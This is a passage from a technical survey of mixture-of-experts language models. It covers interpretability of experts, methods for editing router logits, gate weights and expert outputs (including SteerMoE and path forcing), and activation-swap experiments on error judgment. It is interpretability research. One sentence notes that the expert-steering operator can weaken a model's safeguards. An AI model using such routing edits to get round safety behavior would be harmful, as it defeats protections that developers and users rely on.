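| Lasy and colleagues | Expert choices, router logits, residual stream | Each expert covers many unrelated topics |
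| Ye and colleagues | Top expert in each layer, hidden states, router weights | Paths have clear meanings, single experts don't |
| Wang and colleagues | Hidden states, router logits, usage counts | Usage follows the hidden states and is hard to interpret |

Lasy and colleagues tested the labeling method of Herbst and colleagues. The labels scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE, far below the 0.8 that Herbst and colleagues reported for most experts. The labels for 19% of the OLMoE experts were so narrow that they scored zero.

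Much of the gap comes from differences between the tests. Herbst and colleagues used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so a scorer that always answered "active" would get an F1 of 0.67. Only 15% of the examples in the test by Lasy and colleagues were positive, so the same scorer would get 0.26. Herbst and colleagues also took their positive examples from texts where the expert contributed most, while Lasy and colleagues used any text where the router selected the expert. Lasy and colleagues also used a stricter scorer.

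The two kinds of label also describe different events. For example, an expert might run on 1,000 tokens but contribute strongly to only 50, all closing brackets, and very little to the other 950, which have nothing in common. Ranking its examples by contribution size would suggest a bracket expert, while the full set of tokens routed to it would look like a mixture of unrelated topics. Both descriptions would be accurate. Neither study measured how many experts are like this.

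Herbst and colleagues have some evidence that doesn't rely on the strongest examples. Across a million tokens, they clustered the words that each expert promoted and compared the result with the average for that expert's layer. The experts in OLMoE's late layers differed sharply, most of all when the clusters were narrow. The researchers take this as a sign that the experts perform narrow tasks. But merging clusters generally hides differences, so even an expert with a broad topic would tend to score higher with narrow clusters.

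Wang and colleagues did not record expert outputs, and their usage counts combine all the tokens in a long solution. An expert that closes LaTeX brackets could appear in the solutions to two unrelated problems because both solutions contain formulas. The 60% overlap is therefore as consistent with experts that do narrow tasks as with experts that are uninterpretable. Ye and colleagues left out even more, because their paths include only one of the four experts that gpt-oss-20b runs in each layer, and one of the eight that Qwen3-30B-A3B runs. Their results support paths as a useful unit of analysis, but they can't show that a single expert has no consistent effect on the output.

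The answer may also differ between models, as it did between Qwen3 and Mixtral in the factual-recall experiment. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) built small models with only one neuron per expert. They classed about 15% of the experts as clear specialists and 65% as moderately polysemantic, so even a very small expert may not have a clear meaning.

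The choice of comparison can also reverse a result. *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (2026) tested whether the selected experts suit a token better than alternatives. When the comparison replaced the whole set of experts, the lower-ranked experts did worse than the controls in all 39 tests. When it replaced only the expert under test and kept the higher-ranked experts fixed, the selected expert did better in all 39.

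To test the dispute directly, researchers could record expert choices, gate weights and the length of each selected expert's output vector for the same ordinary text. They could then check whether an expert's label fits every token the expert receives or only those where it contributes strongly. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, recording all three would take about 3 kB per token, or 3 GB for a million tokens.

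## How can a researcher change routing, and what does each change do?

Engmann and colleagues removed experts' contributions, and Lu and colleagues swapped them between runs, both after the router had selected the experts. A researcher can also change the router's selection, but then different experts may run and the gate weights change.

### Six edits to one layer

The layer in the earlier example has four experts, with router logits of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0. Without any edit, experts 1 and 2 run under Qwen3's rule with weights of 0.731 and 0.269.

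The simplest edit adds a bias to one logit. Adding 1.0 to expert 3's logit raises it to 1.5, so expert 3 displaces expert 2. Experts 1 and 3 now run with weights of 0.622 and 0.378, so expert 1 loses weight even though the researcher didn't change its logit. Adding 0.4 instead would change nothing here, and adding 8 would give expert 3 over 99% of the weight.

Replacing all the logits, for example with those from another prompt, sets both the expert choices and the gate weights. With softmax, only the differences between logits affect the result, but with sigmoid scores their absolute values do too.

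A researcher can also force the expert choices directly, as in routing replay. The layer still needs gate weights, which normally come from the original logits. If the researcher forces experts 1 and 4 to run, they get weights of 0.953 and 0.047, so expert 4 runs but adds very little. (Forcing many tokens onto one expert can also overload it.)

Setting the gate weights changes how much each chosen expert contributes to the weighted sum, but not which experts run or what input they receive. The interface has to specify whether the layer then rescales the weights to sum to 1. For example, if the other expert's weight is 0.731 and a researcher raises expert 2's weight to match, both end up at 0.731 without rescaling and 0.5 with it.

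The last two edits act on an expert's output. Zeroing it removes the expert's contribution, just as a gate weight of zero would. Replacing it puts another vector in its place, such as the same expert's output on a different prompt. Neither edit affects which experts run or what the others compute.

| Edit | Expert choices | Gate weights | Where the interface must accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a bias to one logit | May change | Change for all selected experts if the biased expert is among them | After the router's matrix, before selection |
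| Replace all logits | Usually change | Change | Same place |
| Force the expert choices | Set by the researcher | Recomputed from the logits, or set separately | After selection, before the experts run |
| Set the gate weights | Same | Set by the researcher | Before the layer applies them, which in some kernels is inside the expert |
| Zero an expert's output | Same | Same, unless the researcher rescales the rest | After the expert runs, before the sum |
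| Replace an expert's output | Same | Same | Same place |

A researcher has to change logits or expert choices before the layer's experts run. Of the research libraries, only NNsight can do this. The researcher can edit an expert's output later, after the layer sums the experts' outputs, if they have the weights to recompute that output.

### Removing an expert before or after selection

"Removing an expert" can mean banning it before selection or zeroing its output afterwards. For simplicity, suppose each expert outputs a single number: 10 for expert 1, 4 for expert 2 and −6 for expert 3. The table shows how removing expert 1 changes the combined output.

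| Edit | Experts that contribute | Gate weights | Combined output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2 | 0.731, 0.269 | 8.4 |
| Ban expert 1 before selection | 2, 3 | 0.622, 0.378 | 0.2 |
| Zero expert 1's output after selection | 2 | 0.269 | 1.1 |
| Zero it and rescale the rest | 2 | 1 | 4.0 |

When expert 1 is banned, expert 3 replaces it, so the change in the output combines the effects of removing one expert and adding another. A ban therefore tests how well the model performs without expert 1. To test what expert 1 contributed, a researcher can zero it instead, which brings in no substitute.

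Rescaling changes the question again. *RAZOR* (2026) gives a formula for the remaining mixture, which for one expert comes to

$$y' - y = \frac{g_1}{1 - g_1}\,\bigl(y - E_1(h)\bigr)$$

where *y* is the combined output before the removal and *y'* the one after it. The effect depends on how far the expert's output differs from the combined output. An expert that agrees exactly with the rest could have the largest gate weight in the layer, and removing it with rescaling would still change nothing. Without rescaling, the same removal would shrink the output by that expert's whole share. *RAZOR* also shows that the effects of removing several experts don't add up, because their outputs interact and the denominator depends on the whole set. Substitutes bring in further interactions.

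Whether to rescale depends partly on how the router was trained. *What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026), a study of deleting experts to shrink models, found that OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which were trained without rescaling, did better when the remaining experts kept their original scale. Granite and Moonlight, which were trained with rescaling, did better with it.

*Post-Trained MoE Can Skip Half Experts via Self-Distillation* (2026) seems to suggest the opposite. Qwen3-30B-A3B normally rescales its routing weights, but in a fine-tuned version of the model, rescaling them after dropping some of the selected experts lowered accuracy. This is probably because the dropped experts were not replaced, so the remaining experts shared the full weight and each contributed more than it had in training.

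In a model that doesn't rescale the selected experts' weights, those weights also depend on whether a ban is applied before or after the softmax. If the interface sets expert 1's logit to minus infinity before the softmax, the scores of experts 2 and 3 grow to 0.574 and 0.348. If it only leaves expert 1 out of the ranking after the softmax, they stay at 0.224 and 0.136. The same two experts run either way, but their total weight is 0.92 with the first method and 0.36 with the second.

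In a plain softmax router, banning an expert with a very negative logit keeps the ratios between the remaining weights the same, because the ratio between two weights depends only on their own two logits. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) says that such a logit also flattens the differences between the remaining weights, which isn't right for this kind of router. In a sigmoid router, such as the one in GLM-4.5-Air, a ban leaves the other experts' scores unchanged.

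Ternovtsii and Bilak tried several of these edits on a small model with 1,024 one-neuron experts in each of its eight layers. After the words "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", zeroing a single expert's weights cut the probability of "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%. Banning one expert that favored words about time cut the probability of such words by a third, and also banning 99 of its neighbors made no further difference. Banning a random expert had no effect, but this is a weak control because a randomly chosen expert would almost never have run on those prompts anyway.

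In one experiment, banning an expert that favored place names cut the probability of geographic words by 23%. Replacing the expert's output vector instead cut it by 46% and did not affect unrelated prompts. The ban may have had less effect because the router chose another expert with a partly similar function.

The effect of zeroing also depends heavily on the layer. In OLMoE, Engmann and colleagues found that removing one expert moved the residual stream 41 times as far in the last layer as in the first. Removing the two highest-weighted experts in the last layer raised the average loss by 0.155, more than removing seven of the eight active experts in any earlier layer they tested.

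### SteerMoE: raising and lowering chosen experts

SteerMoE is a method for changing a model's behavior by editing router scores while it generates text. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, presented it at the ICLR 2026 conference. For each token, the edit has four steps:

1. Convert the router logits to log-softmax scores, the logarithms of the softmax scores.
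2. Set the score of every expert to be activated to the highest original score plus a small margin, such as 0.01.
3. Set the score of every expert to be deactivated to the lowest original score minus the same margin.
4. Apply softmax, select the top *k* experts and compute the gate weights as usual.

In the four-expert example, the log-softmax scores are −0.495, −1.495, −1.995 and −3.495. Activating expert 3 raises its score to −0.485, so experts 3 and 1 run with almost equal weights (0.5025 and 0.4975). Fayyaz and colleagues chose a small margin because a large one would give the activated expert nearly all the weight.

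The first step, taking the log-softmax, makes no difference in a softmax router because it subtracts the same number from every logit. In a sigmoid router, it would distort the scores. A logit of 2.0 has a sigmoid score of 0.88, but its log-softmax value of −0.495 would give 0.38. An interface that offers this edit for DeepSeek-V3 or GLM-5 should therefore work on the original logits and account for the selection bias that those models add later.

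*Routes of Reasoning* (Wang, Fayyaz and Peng, 2026) states two further conditions. In each layer, the researcher can activate at most *k* experts and must leave at least *k* experts that aren't deactivated. Otherwise some activated experts won't run, or some deactivated ones will run anyway.

Fayyaz and colleagues found experts linked to a behavior by comparing how often each expert ran on two sets of inputs. They wanted models to rely on a supplied document more than on what they had learned in training, so they took questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and ran each with and without the passage containing the answer. An expert's score was the difference between the two rates, so one that ran on 30% of the question's tokens with the passage and 10% without it would score 0.2. They activated experts with high scores and deactivated experts with low ones, applying the same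 edit to every token. In Qwen3-30B-A3B they deactivated 500 of the 6,144 experts and activated none. In gpt-oss-120b they deactivated 100 and activated 5.

The benchmarks measure whether a model follows the document even when it is false. One document says that Google developed the iPod, for example, and Qwen3's answer changed from "Apple" to "Google" after the edit. Accuracy on each benchmark, in percent before and after:

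| Benchmark | Qwen3-30B-A3B | gpt-oss-120b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents that contradict each other | 28 → 45 | 74 → 88 | 40 → 45 |
| Documents without the answer | 47 → 59 | 37 → 43 | 26 → 38 |
| Documents with altered facts (FaithEval) | 52 → 57 | 35 → 42 | 68 → 70 |
| Documents with altered facts (CF-TriviaQA) | 81 → 85 | 52 → 64 | 82 → 82 |
| Single altered sentences (MQuAKE) | 81 → 97 | 83 → 97 | 97 → 94 |
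| Ordinary reading comprehension (control) | 95 → 95 | 95 → 98 | 84 → 83 |

The gains depend on which experts are deactivated, not just how many. When Fayyaz and colleagues used the log-odds ratio to choose 500 experts to deactivate in Qwen3, the model scored 82% on MQuAKE, compared with 97% when they used their own statistic. The log-odds ratio can be large for an expert that ran once on one set and 50 times on the other, a difference that may be noise.

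Activating experts made Qwen3's text less fluent much sooner than deactivating them did. A likely reason is that the edit applies to every token, so activation forces an expert into contexts where it doesn't belong, while deactivation still leaves the router thousands of experts to choose from. The same operator can also weaken a model's safeguards.

Wang and colleagues used the operator to make reasoning models stop sooner. They labeled each step in a model's reasoning by type, such as planning or reflection, found the experts that ran most often in each type, and suppressed or promoted some of them. Across four models and four benchmarks, the edits cut the number of generated tokens by a median of 30.4%, and accuracy never fell by more than half a percentage point. Editing the same number of randomly chosen experts made the answers longer in 14 of the 16 cases.

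This control is better than the one for MQuAKE, but it still somewhat favors the chosen experts, because the researchers tried many configurations on separate development problems and kept the best. They did not select the random sets this way.

### Forcing tokens onto a path

SteerMoE edits separate experts. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, instead forced tokens onto a whole expert path. Ye and colleagues had shown that tokens with similar roles tend to follow similar paths, but that left open whether the path affects what the model writes.

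Athmaram and colleagues built a path for religion by running words such as "prayer", "scripture" and "faith" through Qwen3-30B-A3B and recording the top-ranked expert for each word in every layer. The path consists of the expert that ranked first most often in each layer. During generation, they added 8 to the logit of the path's expert, usually in layers 16 to 31, and let the router pick the other seven experts. For comparison, they applied the same bias to paths made of one randomly drawn expert per layer.

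The clearest result came from colons, which take different paths in Python type annotations and in clock times. When the researchers forced colons in type annotations onto the clock-time path in layers 8 to 39, the share of digits in the text that followed rose from 0.087 to 0.792, compared with 0.018 for the random path.

Athmaram and colleagues describe this as a 44-fold effect, but they compare the clock-time path with the random path, which lowered the share of digits. Compared with the unedited model, the clock-time path increased that share about ninefold. The model mostly wrote strings of digits, such as "188108824081", rather than recognizable times, so the path seems to control a rough format more than the meaning of a clock time.

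Paths for concepts had a much weaker effect on the text. The researchers built the religion path from Chinese words and measured English ones, so that the model couldn't score well by repeating the words used to build the path. Across 60 neutral prompts, such as "Let me tell you about", the religion path gave English religion words 7.1 times the probability that the random path did. For a second, held-out list of words, the ratio was 12.4. The religion path also had a larger effect than any of 30 different random paths.

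A path for money raised the probability of money words to 3.6 times the level with the random path, but not on the second word list. The generated text contained no more money words than with the random path. Of nine concepts, only religion and money had strong effects, while law had a weak one. Medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion and time had no reliable effect. The nature path made religion words more likely and nature words less likely.

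The bias made the model write more digits, but not more about money or religion. Athmaram and colleagues suggest this is because a model that has just written one digit is likely to write another. To test this, they applied the bias only while the model generated the first four tokens. The share of digits still reached 0.60 over 12 tokens, compared with 0.79 when the bias stayed on throughout. Biasing only the first token gave 0.21.

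Another, simpler explanation is that the model would still rarely write a religion word, because the religion path raised the total probability of these words only from 0.12% to 0.83% per token. In a comparable test, the clock-time path raised the probability of clock-time tokens to 46%. The experiments show that digits can keep a run going, but not that religion words would fail to do so if their starting probability were as high.

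The effect transferred poorly to other models. A bias on the religion path produced religion words 3.2 times as often as a bias on a random path in Qwen1.5-MoE, 1.3 times as often in OLMoE and 0.2 times as often in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. In OLMoE, the same bias on the clock-time path left the share of digits unchanged at 0.04.

Athmaram and colleagues also tried the reverse in Qwen3, removing a path's expert in one layer where the router had chosen it without being forced to. This hurt the model's predictions no more reliably than removing a similar expert that wasn't on the path. Forcing a path can change the output, but it remains unclear how much the model relies on such paths in normal use.

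### The chosen expert or its weight?

A strong bias both causes the router to select an expert and raises that expert's gate weight. In a softmax router, adding *s* to the logit of a selected expert multiplies its weight relative to the other selected experts by *e*ˢ, or about 3,000 for a bias of 8. In Qwen3, the expert that the router ranks first normally has a gate weight of about 0.42. The bias raised the weight of the path's experts to about 0.96, which left 4% for the other seven selected experts combined.

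Much of the effect comes from this extra weight. With a bias of 6, the clock-time expert already ranked first in every edited layer, so raising the bias to 8 could hardly affect whether it was selected. The probability of clock-time tokens still rose from 0.139 to 0.457.

Athmaram and colleagues then forced the religion experts into the selected set at a range of fixed weights. At 0.42, religion words were 3.45 times as likely as in the unedited model. At 0.125, an equal share for each of eight experts, the effect disappeared (0.95 times). Forcing in random experts didn't raise religion words above the unedited level at any weight. The choice of experts therefore matters, but only when they have enough weight. The evidence for this is weaker than for the main result, because the increase at 0.42 wasn't statistically significant on the second word list.

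The model rescaled these weights before the experts received them, so the nominal 0.42 became 0.55 and 0.125 became 0.27. An interface should let researchers set gate weights after any rescaling, or at least return the weights the layer finally used.

The OLMoE result has a similar problem. OLMoE doesn't rescale its gate weights, and the bias raised their total from about 0.4 to 0.98, so the routed experts contributed far too much to the residual stream. When the researchers kept the total at its normal level, the share of digits rose from 0.04 to 0.28. But only 4 of 40 outputs began with a valid time, and religion words were still no more likely than in the unedited model. Part of the apparent difference between Qwen3 and OLMoE therefore came from the edit rather than the models.

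This is a good argument for separate controls over expert choices and gate weights. Editing the logits can set both, but it is awkward and only works for some routers. In Qwen3, a researcher can produce any combination by setting each wanted expert's logit to the logarithm of its intended weight and all the others to minus infinity. In the hash layers of DeepSeek-V4, for example, editing the logits can't change which experts are chosen.

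Some models already separate the choice of experts from their weights. In DeepSeek-V3, a researcher could steer the choice through the selection bias alone. With separate controls in every model, a researcher could run the same experiment in each by forcing in an expert at a chosen weight, keeping the total weight fixed, and comparing the result with that of a random expert at the same weight.

### When an edit to the residual stream changes the routing

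Researchers often steer dense models by adding a vector to the residual stream, such as the difference between the average hidden states on truthful and untruthful answers. In an MoE model, later routers take the edited stream as input, so the edit can send tokens to different experts. Every edit in this section can have this effect, because each one changes what a layer adds to the residual stream. Attention can then carry the change to later tokens.

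Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, prevent this by removing the part of the edit that the router can read. Using the matrix *V* from the split by Ye and colleagues, they add only the blind part of the vector *u* to the router input *h*:

$$h' = h + (I - V V^{\top})\,u$$

Suppose a router has two experts, with rows (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and the edit is (2, 1, 4). Without projection, the edit raises the two logits by 2 and 3, which could change both which experts are chosen and how they are weighted. The projected edit is (0, 0, 4), which changes the experts' input but leaves both logits the same. In a model like Qwen3-30B-A3B, the router's logits depend on few of the dimensions, so most of a typical edit should remain after projection. But the projection requires the router's matrix, which users of a private model don't have.

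This preserves routing only at the layer where the researcher makes the edit. Ye and colleagues found that the part one router can't read is also the best predictor of the next router's choice. A change confined to that part can therefore still reroute the token one layer later.

Zhang and colleagues deal with this in two runs. They first run the model without the edit and save the router input *h*⁰ at a set of protected layers. In the edited run, they then correct the router input *h'* at each of these layers:

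$$\tilde{h} = h^0 + (I - V V^{\top})(h' - h^0)$$

Here *V* belongs to the protected layer's own router. The corrected input produces the same router logits as the unedited input and keeps the rest of the edit's effect.

They measured the result in Mixtral using the cosine distance between the edited and unedited logits, which is zero when the two point in the same direction. Without protection, the distance grew from 0.038 in layer 17 to 0.119 in layer 27. With the projection and the correction, it was below 0.00001 in most of the last 16 layers and never above 0.004.

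The correction holds the routing fixed, but it also changes the experts' input, because they receive the corrected vector too. This removes any effect of the edit in the directions that the router uses. To hold only the routing fixed, a researcher could instead force the model to use the expert choices and gate weights from the unedited run, which again requires control over both.

On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models prefer true answers over common misconceptions, the method raised average accuracy across six models from 41.0% to 58.6%, while an ordinary steering method reached 42.2%. The two methods also construct the vector *u* differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of protecting the routing. On another task, Zhang and colleagues tested the same vector with and without protection, and it worked much better with protection in all six models.

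The protected edits also disrupted neighboring facts. In a test that replaced single facts, the new fact became more likely than the original in 96.3% of cases, up from 16.8%. But the models preferred the correct answer to a question about a neighboring fact in only 22.9% of cases, down from 85.0%. The ordinary method changed far fewer target facts (28.8%) and left far more neighboring ones intact (68.8%).

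## Does it matter whether one replaces router logits, the layer's output or the residual stream?

In November 2026, Du and colleagues compared edits to the routing with edits to the residual stream by running the same experiment at each access point in nine MoE models. Replacing router logits could change a model's judgment about as much as replacing the residual stream, but the change rarely depended on whether the new logits came from correct or faulty reasoning.

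### Swapping activations between a correct and a faulty solution

Du and colleagues had the models check one step of a mathematical solution. They took 290 pairs of solutions from PRMBench, a benchmark that labels every step as right or wrong. The two solutions in a pair are identical up to one step, which is correct in one and contains the first error in the other. The model sees the problem and the solution up to and including that step, then answers CORRECT or INCORRECT.

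The unedited models weren't very good at this. Their accuracy ranged from 57% (OLMoE) to 79% (Gemma 4), where guessing would give 50%. Some also leaned heavily towards one answer: Nemotron-3 Nano called 62% of the correct steps incorrect, while OLMoE never did so but caught only 13% of the errors. Du and colleagues therefore measured a margin, which can register a shift too small to change the answer:

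$$M = \frac{\log p(\text{INCORRECT})}{n_I} - \frac{\log p(\text{CORRECT})}{n_C}$$

Here *n_I* and *n_C* are the numbers of tokens in the two answers. A positive margin favors INCORRECT.

Each experiment uses two solutions, a donor and a receiver. The researchers run the model on the donor and save its activations. Then they run it on the receiver, whose text stays the same, and overwrite some of its activations with the donor's. They did this at three access points:

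- **Router logits.** The layer selects and weights experts from the donor's logits, but the experts still process the receiver's vectors.
- **Combined output.** The donor's routed sum replaces the receiver's. Shared experts keep the receiver's values, and the exact boundary varies by architecture.
- **Residual stream after the layer.** The donor's vector replaces everything the model has computed for that token up to this point.

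The researchers made the replacements at one fixed layer per model and, for router logits, also in all MoE layers at once. Each replacement covered either the last token of the step, its last eight tokens, eight tokens around the place where the two solutions first differ, or the whole step. When two steps had different lengths, they matched positions proportionally, so a token could receive activations from a quite different word.

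The experiment had three controls. The first overwrote a receiver with its own activations, which should change nothing, and it changed no verdicts. The second applied a random change of the same length as the real one, to test whether any change of that size would have the same effect. The third used donors from other problems, matched where possible by type and position of error, to test whether the effect depends on the donor coming from the same problem.

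### Two measures: T and D

T measures how far the judgment moves when the two solutions in a pair exchange activations. If *C* is the correct solution and *E* the faulty one, and *M*(*C*←*E*) is the margin on *C* with activations from *E*, then

$$T = \tfrac{1}{2}\Bigl[\bigl(M(C \leftarrow E) - M(C)\bigr) - \bigl(M(E \leftarrow C) - M(E)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

T is positive if the correct step looks more wrong after the exchange and the faulty one looks less wrong. An edit that only makes the model less confident has the same effect, so a positive T does not by itself show that the activations transferred the error.

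D tests for this by keeping the receiver fixed and changing only the donor. The donors *E′* and *C′* are the faulty and correct solutions to a different problem:

$$D = M(\text{receiver} \leftarrow E') - M(\text{receiver} \leftarrow C')$$

Du and colleagues average D over the correct and faulty receivers in each pair. Suppose a model starts with margins of −2 for the correct step and 2 for the faulty one. The table compares an edit that halves every margin with one whose effect depends on the donor's correctness. For simplicity, it treats donors from the same problem and other problems alike.

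| | Edit that halves every margin | Edit that depends on the donor's correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Correct step, faulty donor | −1 | −1 |
| Correct step, correct donor | −1 | −2 |
| Faulty step, correct donor | 1 | 1 |
| Faulty step, faulty donor | 1 | 2 |
| T | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 |

In both cases, swapping activations within the pair moves each margin by 1 towards the other solution's answer, so T is 1 and only D distinguishes the two edits.

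### How far each replacement moved the judgment

At a single layer, replacing the residual stream had a larger effect (T) than replacing either the router logits or the combined output in all 36 comparisons, which covered nine models and four choices of tokens. Over the whole step, replacing the router logits had at most 5.9% of the effect of replacing the residual stream, and replacing the combined output had between 0.3% and 23%. In four models, replacing the residual stream reversed the average judgment, leaving accuracy at 27–37%.

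The experiment's design partly determines this ranking. Replacing the residual stream removes most of the receiver's own computation for a token, whereas replacing the router logits changes only which experts process the token and how much each contributes.

Replacing router logits had much more effect when it was done in every MoE layer. T was then positive in all nine models, ranging from 25% to 134% of the effect of replacing the residual stream at one layer. Replacing the logits had a clearly stronger effect than replacing the residual stream in gpt-oss-120b, and the effects were about equal in the two Nemotron models.

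Replacing the router logits at all layers also had a larger effect than random changes of equal size. The replacement changed 6–23% of verdicts, depending on the model, while the random changes altered 3–11%. The evidence is weak for OLMoE, where T was 0.185 with real logits and 0.139 with random ones. When Du and colleagues excluded nine pairs whose supposed errors were only circular or redundant steps, the interval for that difference included zero.

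In every model, logits from a *different* problem changed even more verdicts (7–35%) than logits from the paired solution. They also altered the router's scores about twice as much, which may explain some of the difference. A high rate of changed verdicts is therefore poor evidence that an edit has transferred anything specific about an error.

Moving the eight-token window from the end of the step to where the solutions first differ narrowed the gap between residual and all-layer routing replacements in all nine models. In gpt-oss-120b, the gap narrowed mainly because the residual replacement became weaker.

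### Whether the movement followed the error

The table shows D for each access point. Bold marks values whose 95% interval lies above zero. The single-layer replacements cover only the last token of the step, while the all-layer replacement covers the whole step.

| Model | Router logits, one layer | Combined output, one layer | Residual stream, one layer | Router logits, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
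| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −0.001 | −0.005 | 0.013 | 0.011 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −0.007 | **0.052** | **0.660** | −0.085 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.001 | **0.064** | **0.168** | −0.013 |
| Nemotron-3.5 Lightning | 0.000 | 0.000 | **0.131** | 0.013 |
| Nemotron-3 Nano | 0.001 | 0.000 | **0.071** | −0.003 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | −0.006 | **0.119** | **0.715** | 0.221 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.005 | **0.035** | **0.148** | 0.016 |
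| gpt-oss-20b | −0.002 | −0.001 | **0.119** | **0.070** |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.006 | **0.044** | **0.196** | −0.005 |

Replacing the residual stream passed this test in eight models, with D positive for both correct and faulty receivers. Replacing the combined output passed for both types of receiver in five models, with smaller values of D. Replacing the router logits at one layer passed in none, although it usually changed which experts ran.

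Replacing logits in all layers gave a clearly positive D only in gpt-oss-20b. Du and colleagues did not correct for testing nine models, and if the true value were zero everywhere, nine independent tests would produce at least one such positive result about a fifth of the time. In six of the other models, the upper end of the interval for D was below 15% of T, so most of the movement did not depend on whether the donor was correct. The intervals for Gemma 4 and OLMoE were too wide to tell whether the same was true there.

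Results from the two gpt-oss models show why both T and D are needed. The all-layer replacement moved the larger model's judgment further (T was 0.428, against 0.297 in the smaller model), but D was positive only in the smaller model.

A positive D can still come from wording, because faulty steps tend to contain different words from correct ones. Du and colleagues checked this by comparing residual replacements from two donors with the *same* label, one of which a text classifier rated as more like an error. If wording explained D, that donor should have pushed the judgment towards INCORRECT. Six of the eight models they could test passed this check. Qwen3.6 failed because it had no clear D. In OLMoE, the difference between donors with the same label was about two thirds as large as D, so much of its apparent sensitivity to errors may be sensitivity to wording.

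### What a probe can read from each record

Du and colleagues also measured how much of this information each record retains by training probes to tell correct steps from faulty ones. They report AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen faulty step higher than a randomly chosen correct one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. They kept all solutions to the same problem together when splitting the data into training and test sets, so a probe couldn't do well by recognizing a problem.

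In one middle layer of gpt-oss-120b, the results were:

| Record | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Residual stream | 0.881 |
| Router input | 0.885 |
| Router logits | 0.860 |
| Gate weights, listed by expert | 0.704 |
| Expert choices alone | 0.670 |

The small loss from router input to logits is what one would expect. The logits are *Wh*, so any linear probe with weights *p* on the logits is also a linear probe on the input:

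$$p \cdot (W h) = (W^{\top} p) \cdot h$$

A probe on the input can therefore match a probe on the logits, apart from fitting errors, and can also use directions the router ignores. Selection loses much more information, because it discards the scores of every expert that didn't run.

Across the eight models with probe results, AUROC for router logits ranged from 0.801 to 0.884. A classifier given only the words and word pairs in the step reached 0.743 on the pairs used for five of these models. Router logits scored 0.057 to 0.124 higher than this text-only baseline in all five, but gate weights scored lower than it in three. There is no text-only result for gpt-oss-120b, but it judged the same 290 pairs, so the baseline would probably be similar. Its gate weights and expert choices would then be less informative than the text, which an outsider already has.

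That comparison understates what a full routing record contains, because each probe used a single layer. Wang and colleagues, in *Routes of Reasoning*, trained probes to identify which of six kinds of reasoning Qwen3-30B-A3B was doing at each token. The score was F1 averaged over the six kinds. Logits from one layer reached 0.608 and the residual stream reached 0.658, but logits from nine neighboring layers together reached 0.659. On whole passages, a probe that used only expert choices from four layers scored 0.701, compared with 0.096 for always guessing the most common kind. (The scores for tokens and passages are not directly comparable.)

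Combining layers may help because each router uses different information. Ye and colleagues found that the part of the hidden state that can affect a router's logits changes substantially from one layer to the next, while the rest is much more stable.

### Readable information and used information

The logits thus contained information about errors, but replacing them rarely transferred that information to the judgment. A model may not use everything a probe can find, a point that *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) traces to work by Hewitt and Liang in 2019. The paper also describes amnesic probing, a 2021 method in which Elazar and colleagues removed the information a probe had found and measured whether the model's behavior changed. They found that a probe's success was a poor guide to how important the information was to the model's behavior.

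In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained tiny transformers on sequences of nested brackets such as ([{}]), where each closing bracket has to match the most recent open one. Probes could read the nesting depth from the residual stream, but removing the directions the probes used left accuracy unchanged on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the model's attention to the matching bracket cut accuracy by 97 percentage points, while blocking attention to a random position cut it by 1.4.

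Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that replacing some middle-layer activations in the image models it examined changed the model's count of objects, even though probes could decode little about the count from those activations. A low probe AUROC is therefore not a good reason to leave out a hook point.

Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026), in *Routing Divergence Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Influence in Same-Weight MoE Self-Distillation*, reached a similar conclusion about routing by another method. They ran the same questions with and without a worked example in the prompt, and split the change in each layer's routed sum into two parts:

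$$\sum_i g'_i E_i(h') - \sum_i g_i E_i(h) = \underbrace{\sum_i (g'_i - g_i)\, E_i(h)}_{\text{routing}} + \underbrace{\sum_i g'_i \bigl(E_i(h') - E_i(h)\bigr)}_{\text{content}}$$

The primed values come from the run with the example. Adding only the routing part at every MoE layer of the run without the example changed 3.1–4.0% of the predicted tokens in three models. This was less than half the effect of the example, and random vectors of the same length reproduced 58–74% of the routing part's effect. The content part's effect depended much more on direction. It was 5.6 to 80 times that of random vectors of the same length, compared with 1.5 to 2.1 times for the routing part.

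Routing still affects behavior. Athmaram and colleagues changed what Qwen3 wrote by biasing its router logits, and Wang and colleagues shortened its reasoning by suppressing experts associated with planning. But even there, the information that could be read from routing did not reliably predict what an edit would do. How often the model used its "reflection" experts predicted quite well where it was checking its work, with an AUROC of 0.863 on new datasets. Yet suppressing those experts made Qwen3's reasoning 5% longer on 100 mathematics problems, while suppressing the planning experts made it 22% shorter. Wang and colleagues explain that each new round of checking begins with a plan, so the rounds continue if planning is intact.

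### Limits of the comparison

Du and colleagues studied one task, judging steps in mathematical solutions, and mostly used errors written for a benchmark. They repeated the single-layer comparison with naturally occurring errors in three models. Replacing the residual stream again had the larger effect, but they did not measure D in this comparison.

The access points also differed in how much they covered. The D results for the residual stream cover one layer and one token, while the all-layer results for router logits cover the whole step. There are no D results for replacing the combined output in all layers.

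Replacement can also put a model into a state that would never occur normally. In the all-layer experiment, each router used scores from one text while its experts processed another. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, saw an extreme case in a dense model. A probe on the model's hidden states detected wrong solutions with an AUROC of 0.95. But when they blended those states equally with hidden states from a correct solution, accuracy fell from 65% to zero. They conclude that the signal is diagnostic rather than causal. An edit that destroys the model's output is weak evidence for that, because it can't show how the model normally uses the information.

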